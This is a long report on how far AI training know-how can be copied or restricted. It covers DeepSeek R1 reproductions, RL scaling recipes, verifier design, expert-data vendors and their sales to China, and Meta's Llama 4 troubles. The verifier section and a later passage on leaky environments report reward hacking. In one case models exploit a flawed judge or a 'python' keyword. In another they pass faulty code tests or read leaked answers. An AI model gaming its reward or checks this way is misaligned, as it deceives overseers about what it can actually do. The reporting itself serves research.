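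They released the code and the problems, so a team starting in April 2025 could download the fixes. A team starting in February would have scored more than a third lower than DeepSeek because of the missing details.

### Other reproductions and DeepSeek's later disclosures

Hugging Face began a project to rebuild the missing parts of R1 within days of its release. Its engineers first checked that they could reproduce DeepSeek's published scores with DeepSeek's own models. *Open-R1* reports that they did so in the first week on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A February update, *Open R1* (2025), announced a dataset of worked solutions. The engineers had used 512 chips to generate 180,000 solutions a day with R1, then kept 220,000 problems for which at least one solution was correct. A seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this dataset matched DeepSeek's own model of the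 same size.

By May the project had released 350,000 solutions in mathematics, coding and science, and a recipe that again matched the small model. According to a copy of the project's log on Ecosyste.ms, this completed only the first step of the plan. All the solutions came from R1, so the project had shown how to copy R1 by distillation, which requires access to the finished model, but not yet how to train a model like R1 from a base model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, covers both routes and reports that teams reached comparable performance with similar procedures and fully open data.

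DeepSeek published a revised version of its paper in *Nature* in September 2025, with a long supplement. The supplement gave the learning rate, the number of answers per question (16) and the length limit, which DeepSeek had doubled to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps of training R1-Zero. The model's score jumped at that point. The supplement also gave a training cost of $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This figure excludes the base model and preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

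DeepSeek set the clipping limit, ε, to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1. This was fifty times the usual value, and it let a token's probability rise from 1% to 11% before training stopped increasing it. The paper says that this setting "plays a crucial role", because a lower value discards the learning signal from many tokens and a higher one can make training unstable. Yu and colleagues had found the same limit to be a problem six months earlier and fixed it with a much smaller increase. They beat DeepSeek's score without recovering its setting.

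DeepSeek still hasn't published its full collection of training problems. The supplement describes them (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming and so on) and gives examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, had complained that secrecy about the data made some of the model's behaviour hard to explain. The missing data hinders scientists studying R1 more than imitators, who can train on other problems.

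### Which choices matter at scale

DAPO's changes helped in one run of moderate size. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested many such choices in much longer runs, mostly on a model with eight billion parameters. They fitted each run to an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of unseen problems that the model solves after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is its starting score. *A* is the ceiling that the run approaches, *C*mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. The distinction between *A* and *B* matters to anyone trying to copy a recipe, because a team can use more compute to make up for an efficiency trick it doesn't know, but not to get past the run's ceiling.

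Some choices did raise the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them round numbers slightly differently, a problem Microsoft also ran into. Doing the model's final calculation with more precise, 32-bit numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's training formula with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling considerably. Larger batches gave worse results early on but better results in the end, so a newcomer who relied on short trials would have picked a batch size that was too small.

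Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. Most removals slowed training but barely changed the ceiling. Even the 32-bit fix made little difference on the eight-billion-parameter model, though it still helped on a larger one. A missing detail that matters a great deal in a weak recipe may therefore hardly matter in a strong one, so it is risky for a regulator to rely on any single secret.

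ScaleRL also contains almost nothing new. Its parts came from papers by other developers, including the Chinese company MiniMax, which had published the 32-bit fix. Finding out which parts to combine took a lot of computing. The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, on newer chips than those used for R1-Zero and R1, which together took 147,000. Readers get the result for free and can also use the curves to save money, because Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted the end of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its first half.

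### Designing the verifier

All of these recipes assume that the verifier scores answers correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when it doesn't.

Programs that check mathematical answers usually go wrong by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In one audit, four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the solution. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by rewriting their questions so that every answer was a whole number. If the answer was 11 − 2√6, they asked for the sum of 11, 2 and 6 instead. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check.

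Tests of code more often go wrong by accepting a faulty program. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled, the attack found an incorrect repair that passed the tests. DeepSeek had an older model write tests for programming-contest problems. It threw out tests that gave wrong results on correct programs, then selected tests that caught faulty ones. An outsider can copy this procedure but needs a supply of both correct and faulty programs.

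When a model judges essays or advice against a written rubric, both the criteria and the judge can be wrong. In one experiment, the judge scored phrases that introduce reasoning too highly, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:" with no answer. DeepSeek had a milder version of this problem. When it rewarded R1 using a model trained to recognise helpful answers, the reward kept rising while R1 got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

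A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful, provided the mistakes are random. In a simple model of the problem, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If a verifier rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts 40% of incorrect ones, *J* is 0.2, and the model should still learn, but slowly. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct.

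Verifier errors do far more damage when the model can learn to trigger them. When researchers made a verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write "python", and its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier.

In reinforcement learning, unpublished craft probably matters most in building verifiers. An outsider can build a decent mathematics verifier from public software, and random errors in it won't ruin the result. A verifier for open-ended work is harder to replace, because training a model against it is in effect a search for its weaknesses. However, developers can buy rubrics and practice environments from vendors.

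### Improvement from random rewards

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *J* is zero for a verifier that gives random rewards, so the model should have learned nothing from them.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and again found that random rewards helped Qwen. They did little for Meta's Llama 3.1, or made it worse. The paper attributes this to contamination, since Qwen had probably seen test problems during pretraining. Some of the gain may also be illusory, because the question format can make the base model score below its real ability until training removes the handicap.

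*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation. With random rewards, the clipping limit makes a model more confident in answers it already favours, which helps if those answers tend to be right. The researchers believe Qwen had not already seen the problems they used for training, but they note that Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from.

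In a newer experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo 2, saved at different points in training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. They still came out differently. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

A base model with an undisclosed training history can therefore make a mediocre recipe look good. A team that tests a new algorithm only on Qwen may credit the algorithm with skills the model learned in pretraining. R1 has a similar complication. DeepSeek says that the pretraining data for V3, R1's base model, included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a good deal of reasoning in mathematics and code. It thinks this helped the model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then reinforce.

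DAPO also used a Qwen model, but every row of its table starts from the same base model, so Qwen's earlier training cannot by itself explain why the score rose from 30 to 50. The same changes might have raised the score less on another base model.

The random-reward results give regulators reason to focus on the base model more than the algorithm. Qwen's training data is secret, but its parameters are available to download, so an imitator can benefit from that training without knowing what it involved. Restricting the release of strong base models would hinder imitators more than hiding the details of GRPO, although it would do nothing about the models already released.

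### The strongest open recipes in 2026

DAPO's fixes are now standard settings. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes the open recipe used with Olmo 3, which drops groups with identical rewards, weights every token equally, and sets the lower and upper clipping limits to 0.2 and 0.272. For the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues built on open reasoning datasets from several other projects, including one from NVIDIA. Even this release has small gaps; *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes, for example, that nobody documented the training step at which the team saved one of its final models.

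The method also works on a small budget. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, a set of fully open models with at most 2.7 billion parameters (Ai2, *Introducing Olmicro*). Applying reinforcement learning directly to the largest base model raised its MATH-500 score from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, is probably the most capable model with a largely public recipe. NVIDIA describes the Nemotron family as having open weights, training data and recipes. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* reports that in June 2026 the model scored 48 on an index of general ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That was the best result for an American open-weight model, but it was six points below China's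 Kimi K2.6, and the leading closed models were further ahead.

Ultra may also be only partly open. A Hacker News commenter quotes documentation for a Nemotron model which says that the released datasets contain 8–10 trillion of the 25 trillion tokens used in pretraining, and that most of the code is missing. If the same is true of Ultra, outsiders would need a good deal of their own data to follow its recipe. Olmo 3 doesn't have this gap, but it is a weaker model.

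The gap between Nemotron and the closed models can't be attributed to secret reasoning recipes alone, because the models also differ in size, data and compute. DAPO is a cleaner comparison, in which the gap closed in two months, but it covered only mathematics with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering when it released R1, because each attempt took too long to evaluate. A rule against general agents depends on that kind of long, hard-to-score task, for which the public record of reproductions is much smaller. NVIDIA designed Nemotron 3 Ultra for such work and published much of the recipe, so the record is already growing.

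## Expert training data bought from vendors

A developer that struggles to write good verifiers for open-ended work can buy them. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake recruit lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists, then sell their work to model developers. Technical reports rarely describe this trade. But it has suppliers, prices and contracts, so a government might find it easier to regulate than engineers' unwritten know-how.

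### What the vendors sell

The simplest product is a worked answer, which a specialist writes in response to a request and a developer uses for supervised fine-tuning. A preference judgement records which of two answers a specialist thinks is better, or how good a single answer is. A rubric lists what a good answer has to do. The most elaborate product is a reinforcement learning environment. According to seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, some developers build their own and ask vendors only for examples of reasoning that fit it.

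凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the people who do this work, explains that rubrics have become so important because there is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Developers have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for such work, which in effect means putting tacit knowledge into words. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes Mercor looking for a start-up's technical chief who could authorise access to a large private codebase.

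Environments take far more work than single answers. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days building simulated firms, with internal files and working software, for one set of tests. If each worked that long, the project took roughly five to ten years of specialists' time. Dagher also cites an Epoch AI estimate that a faithful copy of a workplace chat program like Slack costs about $300,000. *The data industry is still immature* (tomwong001) gives a higher figure, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly spend over $1 million on a single environment.

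### From a specialist's draft to a reward

The feature follows Katya (not her real name), a writer who lost her marketing work to AI and joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people were inventing requests that users might make of a chatbot. For each request, they wrote an ideal answer and a long list of criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers called the customer "the client" and never told Katya who it was or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor soon cancelled it. Her next job was to grade conversations between a chatbot and its users, partly on whether the tone was appropriate.

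A developer can use the ideal answer for fine-tuning and turn the criteria into a reward. In a simple version, another model checks each answer against the list, and the reward is

*r* = Σ *wⱼ* × *sⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

Here *sⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wⱼ* is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for an advertising email gives 5 points for stating the price correctly, 3 for staying under 150 words and 2 for avoiding exaggerated claims. An email that states the price correctly and doesn't exaggerate but is too long gets 7/10, or 0.7. If the model's other attempts average less than that, GRPO makes the words of this one more likely.

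A model learns the mistakes in its rubric. If the writer had given 8 of the 10 points for brevity, the model would have learned to write short emails with the wrong price. Someone has to notice this, trace it to the rubric and ask for a correction. Dagher describes developers coming back to vendors repeatedly as they discover what a model still can't do.

No one involved sees the whole process. Katya knew why she had included each criterion but not what the client did with it. A vendor knows how it chose and checked its writers but may never see the training run. The developer knows which purchases helped but may not know who produced them. Its contract may also prevent it from naming the vendor, as Microsoft's may. Developers also pay to keep some material from rivals. Dagher reports that an environment sold exclusively to one customer costs four to five times as much as one the vendor can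 resell.

### The size of the trade

The best recent figures are for Mercor, which had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. These figures come from a financial document obtained by the news site The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

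Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. The Information reports that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January. Surge took in over $1 billion in 2024, compared with a reported $870 million for Scale, according to *Feeding the machine*. *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* notes that Surge overtook Scale without outside investors.

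| Vendor | Reported revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion a year | Annualised rate in 2026 |
| Surge | Over $1 billion | 2024 |
| Scale | $870 million | 2024 |

These figures don't give a reliable ranking because they cover different periods. An annualised rate is what a company would earn in a year if its revenue continued at the pace of a shorter period. Mercor's annualised revenue rate in June was $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, but its revenue averaged about $102 million a month over the first half of the year. Projects can also end suddenly, as Katya's did.

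Vendors pass on most of the money. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $410 million of the $614 million, leaving about $205 million for its own staff, computing and other costs. Its gross margin, the share left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Gross revenue measures what developers spend, but the $205 million is a better guide to what they pay Mercor for finding specialists, organising them and checking their work. A developer without Mercor would have to do that work itself, but could hire many of the same specialists.

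### The Mercor breach

Mercor's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so it holds information about how several competitors train their models. In late March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, free software that programmers use to connect to AI models. The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor was among the companies affected, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data and began auctioning it.

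According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the stolen data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Together these make up roughly all of the four terabytes, so most of the data was personal material about contractors. But thousands of rubrics would fit in a few gigabytes, so even a small part of the data could matter a great deal to a rival.

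The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed how developers select data, what instructions they give labellers, and what training strategies they use. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, and the suspension was still in place in July. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

Developers had already worried about sharing a vendor. Google planned to stop using Scale after Meta bought a stake in it in 2025, because rivals feared that technical information would leak, according to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Mercor also had an early employee who embezzled company funds, according to Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). Even a developer that guards its own offices closely depends on its vendors' security.

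The value of the exposed material to rivals is unknown. Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "billions and billions of value" and said it was now available to China (ajing, 2026). Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, points out that outsiders don't know how much training data or process information was in the stolen files. A buyer might have got years of work or mostly interview videos. The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, less than the over $1.5 million Mercor was paying contractors each day.

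Mercor kept growing after the breach. By July it had bought Deeptune, a company that makes reinforcement learning environments, and was in talks about an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its 2025 valuation (Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Meta managed without Mercor for at least three months, which suggests that a large developer can replace one vendor. But Meta had other suppliers, including Scale, so its example doesn't show that a developer could replace all of them.

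### Sales to Chinese developers

The same companies sell to developers in China. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. This rough estimate came from two entrepreneurs in the industry, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the estimate covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for environments.

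*The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter summarising the Forbes article, says that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. Mercor's revenue for the whole half-year was $614 million, so that share was at most about $12 million. Another American vendor, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. If the $500 million estimate is right, either AfterQuery sells them far more than this minimum or most of the money goes to other vendors.

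The items Tencent wanted to buy at a conference in Seoul included training data for finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. In November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese developers, though its evidence varied by company. According to EconoTimes, data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. ChinaTalk did not establish that any of the sales covered cybersecurity or biology.

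Some of these sales involve standard datasets that a vendor can offer to several customers. A vendor may learn how to produce a certain kind of rubric on a custom project for an American developer, then use the same methods to make a dataset that anyone can buy. According to Forbes, ready-made data may save Chinese developers time they would otherwise spend testing training approaches. They could therefore gain some of the know-how without anyone disclosing a secret.

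The December dispute was partly about Mercor's sales of training data to Chinese customers, which founders of its competitors Micro1 and Scale publicly criticised. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that Mercor's chief executive confirmed having such customers, said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The 1% and 2% figures may refer to different periods, so both may be correct. Scale's founders can point out that the company walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but Mercor's rivals would also benefit if customers left it.

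Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### China's own vendors

Chinese developers can also buy from a growing number of domestic suppliers. In September 2026 UniPat, a supplier less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba leading and Tencent participating. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) lists Humanlaya and Copula Lab among UniPat's competitors and puts the Chinese boom about half a year behind the American one.

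Vendors can charge 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan for one that shows a complete piece of work. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost 10 million to 30 million yuan.

Quality is a serious problem. Chinese developers have begun to calculate what they gain from each purchase and to run ablations on it, and 硅星人 reports that they have blacklisted vendors whose data was a mess. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, complain of unreliable environments from domestic vendors and found that two thirds of the environments released by the Chinese company Xiaomi leaked information through their Git logs, the records of code changes. A model can use such a leak to find the answer without doing the work. CMLKevin and Sun hope to audit environments for Chinese developers, so they have an interest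 in publicizing the problem, but flawed tasks are common elsewhere too. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software faults, and an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark found substantial problems in 59.4% of them.

These problems help explain why Chinese developers would buy from Americans. Dagher recounts that Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. In tomwong001's slightly different account, Chinese developers thought the data on sale was poor and preferred to make their own, and ByteDance and Alibaba had internal teams of annotators. By autumn, investors were putting large sums into Chinese vendors. It is too early to say whether these vendors will match the American ones, but a ban on American sales would give them more customers.

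### Dagher's case for restricting sales

Ibrahim Dagher, a law and philosophy student at Yale, makes the most detailed proposal for a ban in a September 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare. He argues that training data is as essential as chips, yet the United States restricts only chips. He writes that virtually no law governs what American data vendors sell to Chinese AI companies.

He would build on an existing rule. In 2024 President Biden issued an order against bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China and other "countries of concern". The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Justice Department turned the order into its Data Security Program the following year. The program excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets,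 so it doesn't cover most of what Mercor or Surge sells.

Dagher wants the president to sign a new order and have the Justice Department write a rule on "AI development services". The rule would list types of data, such as expert reasoning and reinforcement learning environments, and bar vendors from selling them to listed Chinese developers. Vendors would have to find out who really owns any other customer and what that customer will train with the data. A vendor that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable.

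The word "services" is there because IEEPA does not let a president directly regulate "informational materials", and a ban on publishing data could also violate the First Amendment. Dagher would therefore target data that a vendor makes to a customer's specification and exempt anything open to the general public. This may leave a gap for standard datasets that a vendor sells to several developers, which are neither custom services nor free to the public. If the rule didn't clearly cover these datasets, vendors could sell more of them.

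Dagher responds to the objection that data is hard to control by arguing that vendors have only a handful of large, well-known customers. Vendors also employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom could report a violation and receive 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty under existing whistleblower law. But Katya's experience suggests that contractors may not know the client's name, in which case they couldn't report that it is Chinese. The useful informants would then mostly be among a vendor's few hundred permanent staff.

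Chinese buyers could also disguise their purchases. Lawfare has pointed out that, under the rule on personal data, IEEPA doesn't reach sales to buyers who appear to be American, and that a company in a third country could resell the data to China. Dagher's proposed duty to identify customers might catch a careless front company. He concedes that some data will get through, as some chips do, but thinks raising China's costs is worthwhile. However, the existing program may not be a strong foundation, because another Lawfare article says it appears to have stalled.

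Sean Cai, a data consultant, had a different objection. He told Forbes that restrictions would hurt open-source AI in the United States, because only the two or three richest developers could afford to build their own networks of experts. His argument would follow if vendors need Chinese sales to stay in business. Mercor clearly doesn't if those sales bring in only 1 or 2% of its revenue, but a smaller vendor such as AfterQuery might.

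The vendors have said little. When Forbes asked about their Chinese customers, Mercor declined to comment, and AfterQuery and Surge said that they do not disclose customers. None of the three responded to the New York Post when it reported criticism from Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, and neither did Turing, another vendor with reported Chinese customers. McCaul said that a company wanting government contracts should not help Chinese companies the Pentagon has linked to the military (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). This threat may have little effect, since *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (观察者网, 2026) describes Surge's contracts with the Army and Air Force as small. In October a report from a group called CASE warned that the sales endanger national security, according to *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026).

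China has considered its own controls. Dagher reports that its commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of important training data abroad.

### Vendors as a control point

One clear advantage of vendors as a control point is that a regulator can find them. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold over 75% of the market. They keep contracts and payment records, and their largest customers are well known.

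This advantage may shrink. Mercor expects foundation model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large companies in other industries. A vendor with thousands of customers would find it much harder to check what each is training.

The vendors also have no exclusive claim on experts' labor, the scarcest thing they sell. Doctors and lawyers can work directly for a developer, for a Chinese vendor, or for a new company in a third country. Managing them is harder than finding them. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and, in a passage Dagher quotes, concluded that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that maintaining quality while expanding is the main bottleneck. Knowing how to do this gives established vendors a real lead, but a newcomer can learn it, like the laser builders' skill, by hiring someone who has it or by making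 enough mistakes.

How much a restriction would slow a developer down depends on how much the data improves its models, and spending is a poor measure of that. Developers may pay for exclusivity before anyone knows whether the data works, because they fear a rival will benefit. They also buy data that turns out to be useless. Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that customers have occasionally cut back, and describes labelling companies as important but not absolutely crucial.

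There is little direct evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but this is a judgement about finished models that also changed in other ways. Mercor has published something closer to an experiment. Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for training one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. After training, the model solved 27.3% of a separate set of 480 tasks on the first attempt, up from 16.1%, a gain of about 54 tasks. Mercor had an obvious interest in a good result, and the figures don't show how much the model would have gained from the same amount of practice in free environments.

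A ban like Dagher's might still delay Chinese developers, which is all he intends it to do. A tool-only rule would have to stop both American and Chinese developers from buying environments that train general agents, and from hiring the specialists directly. It would also have to keep environments for bounded tasks on sale, and a regulator would struggle to separate the two kinds because the same simulated law firm can train a tool that checks contracts or an agent that runs the office.

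## Well-funded developers that fell short, and what they did next

A rich developer can buy chips, expert data and engineers' time, so if its model still disappoints, it may have lacked know-how. Meta is the best-known case. It had published an unusually detailed report on Llama 3. By the end of 2024 it was using a cluster of 100,000 chips for Llama 4, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Critics widely panned Llama 4 when it came out in April 2025, as Kahn (2026) recalls in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta later admitted that some of the published scores came from specialised versions it hadn't released.

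### What may have gone wrong with Behemoth

The trouble centred on Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, from which Meta distilled two smaller ones, Maverick and Scout. The most detailed explanation comes from *Meta Superintelligence*, an article by Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They believe the causes were chunked attention, a change in how the model used its experts, a new source of web pages, and poorly tested scaling, but they do not claim that Meta has confirmed this.

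*Chunked attention* saves computing work on long texts. Normally each token can draw on every token before it, so the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the text's length, *n*. Chunked attention cuts the text into blocks of *c* tokens and lets each token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block:

ordinary pairs ≈ *n*² / 2

chunked pairs ≈ *n* × *c* / 2

Splitting a text of 64,000 tokens into blocks of 8,000 cuts the number of token pairs the model processes from about two billion to 256 million. But token 8,001 begins a new block and can't attend to anything before it, so a model that works out an intermediate result at the end of one block may be unable to use it in the next. Some of Behemoth's layers did cover the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think this wasn't enough for long reasoning.

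A *sliding window* avoids the sudden break because each token can draw on a fixed number of tokens just before it, wherever it falls in the text. Microsoft used windows of only 512 tokens in five of every six attention layers of MAI-Thinking-1, and the model still reasons well. Meta could have read about this method, since *MAI-Thinking-1* credits it to a 2020 paper. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta lacked good tests on long texts, which would have shown that chunked attention was unsuitable for a reasoning model. If they are right, Meta needed better tests rather than a secret design.

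The second suspected fault concerns the routing of tokens in a mixture of experts. Under the usual method, *token choice*, the model picks the best few experts for each token, which can leave some chips waiting. *Expert choice* reverses the selection, so that each expert takes the *N* tokens that suit it best:

*N* = *K* × *T* / *E*

*T* is the number of tokens in the batch, *E* is the number of experts, and *K* is the average number of experts per token. With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and a *K* of 1, every expert takes 8,000 tokens and no chip waits. But several experts may take the same token while other tokens get none.

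A bigger problem appears when people use the model, because it writes one token at a time. An expert that learned to choose from 128,000 tokens now has only a handful, one from each conversation in progress, and its choice can't depend on tokens the model hasn't written yet. Developers therefore usually finish training with token choice. Meta also switched to it partway through, but Patel and colleagues say that performance dropped and the model ended up meaningfully worse than one trained with token choice throughout.

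Microsoft stayed with token choice and added a penalty for using experts unevenly. It found that the exact form of the penalty hardly mattered, but that counting tokens across the whole batch instead of separately on each chip was important. A team new to mixture-of-experts models could easily get that wrong, and Meta was fairly new to them, since Llama 3 wasn't one.

The other two suspected causes are less technical. During the run, Meta switched from public sources such as Common Crawl to pages from its own web crawler. These pages should have been better, but the team struggled to clean and deduplicate them because it hadn't tested its methods on so much text. Researchers were also pursuing competing ideas, nobody was in a position to choose between them, and some design choices went into the model without proper ablations.

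In an ablation described in Microsoft's report, putting experts in every layer looked about as good as putting them in every other layer when engineers counted FLOP. When they measured training time, putting experts in every layer was 18 to 27% less efficient.

Meta's own account is much vaguer. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of its next major model, doesn't mention Behemoth. It describes a "ground-up overhaul" in which Meta spent nine months improving its model architecture, optimisation and data curation. These areas overlap with the faults on SemiAnalysis's list, but any developer would work on them between models, so this only weakly confirms the list.

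### What Meta bought, and what it got

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data vendor, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally recruited researchers from rivals. SemiAnalysis puts the typical offer at $200 million over four years, about a hundred times what the researchers' peers earned.

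Even so, senior staff at OpenAI refused offers of a billion dollars from Meta, and two start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders, Thinking Machines and SSI, reportedly declined to sell to it.

Ten months after the Scale deal, Meta released Muse Spark. It ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, according to *Life After Llama*. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Muse Spark scored 89.5%, while the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. Muse Spark beat those models on a hard health benchmark. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 doctors on its health training data, so this lead may come more from bought expertise than from better methods. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and at long tasks for agents.

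Meta also reported that its new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute to match Llama 4 Maverick. This is probably the best evidence that know-how had been part of the problem, because simply using more chips wouldn't reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance. The figure is Meta's own, though, and it comes from a series of small models. Meta had once explained its recipes at length, but this time it disclosed neither the architecture nor the training data, so outsiders can't tell which changes produced the gain.

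By August 2026 Meta was competing on price, with new models that Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* describes as competitive in performance at much lower cost. But a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading labs in its models and in how it developed them.

Meta's strongest models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, followed in October. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Meta says in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it went from rebuilding its training system to "pushing the frontier" in 14 months. On the scores available at launch, the two models were level with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but below Claude Opus 5.5, according to LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026).

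Independent tests were less favorable. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt its index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, which are harder to train for. Muse Wonder scored 44 on the new version (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). When the new index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine component tests, but its overall score can't have been above 50, because Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places and a Google model came sixth with 50.

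Muse Wonder also cost more, at $6.95 per task in these tests, compared with $1.27 for the higher-scoring GPT-6.1 Sol. Meta's price advantage was in small models. Muse Ember, released in November, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

### xAI and Microsoft

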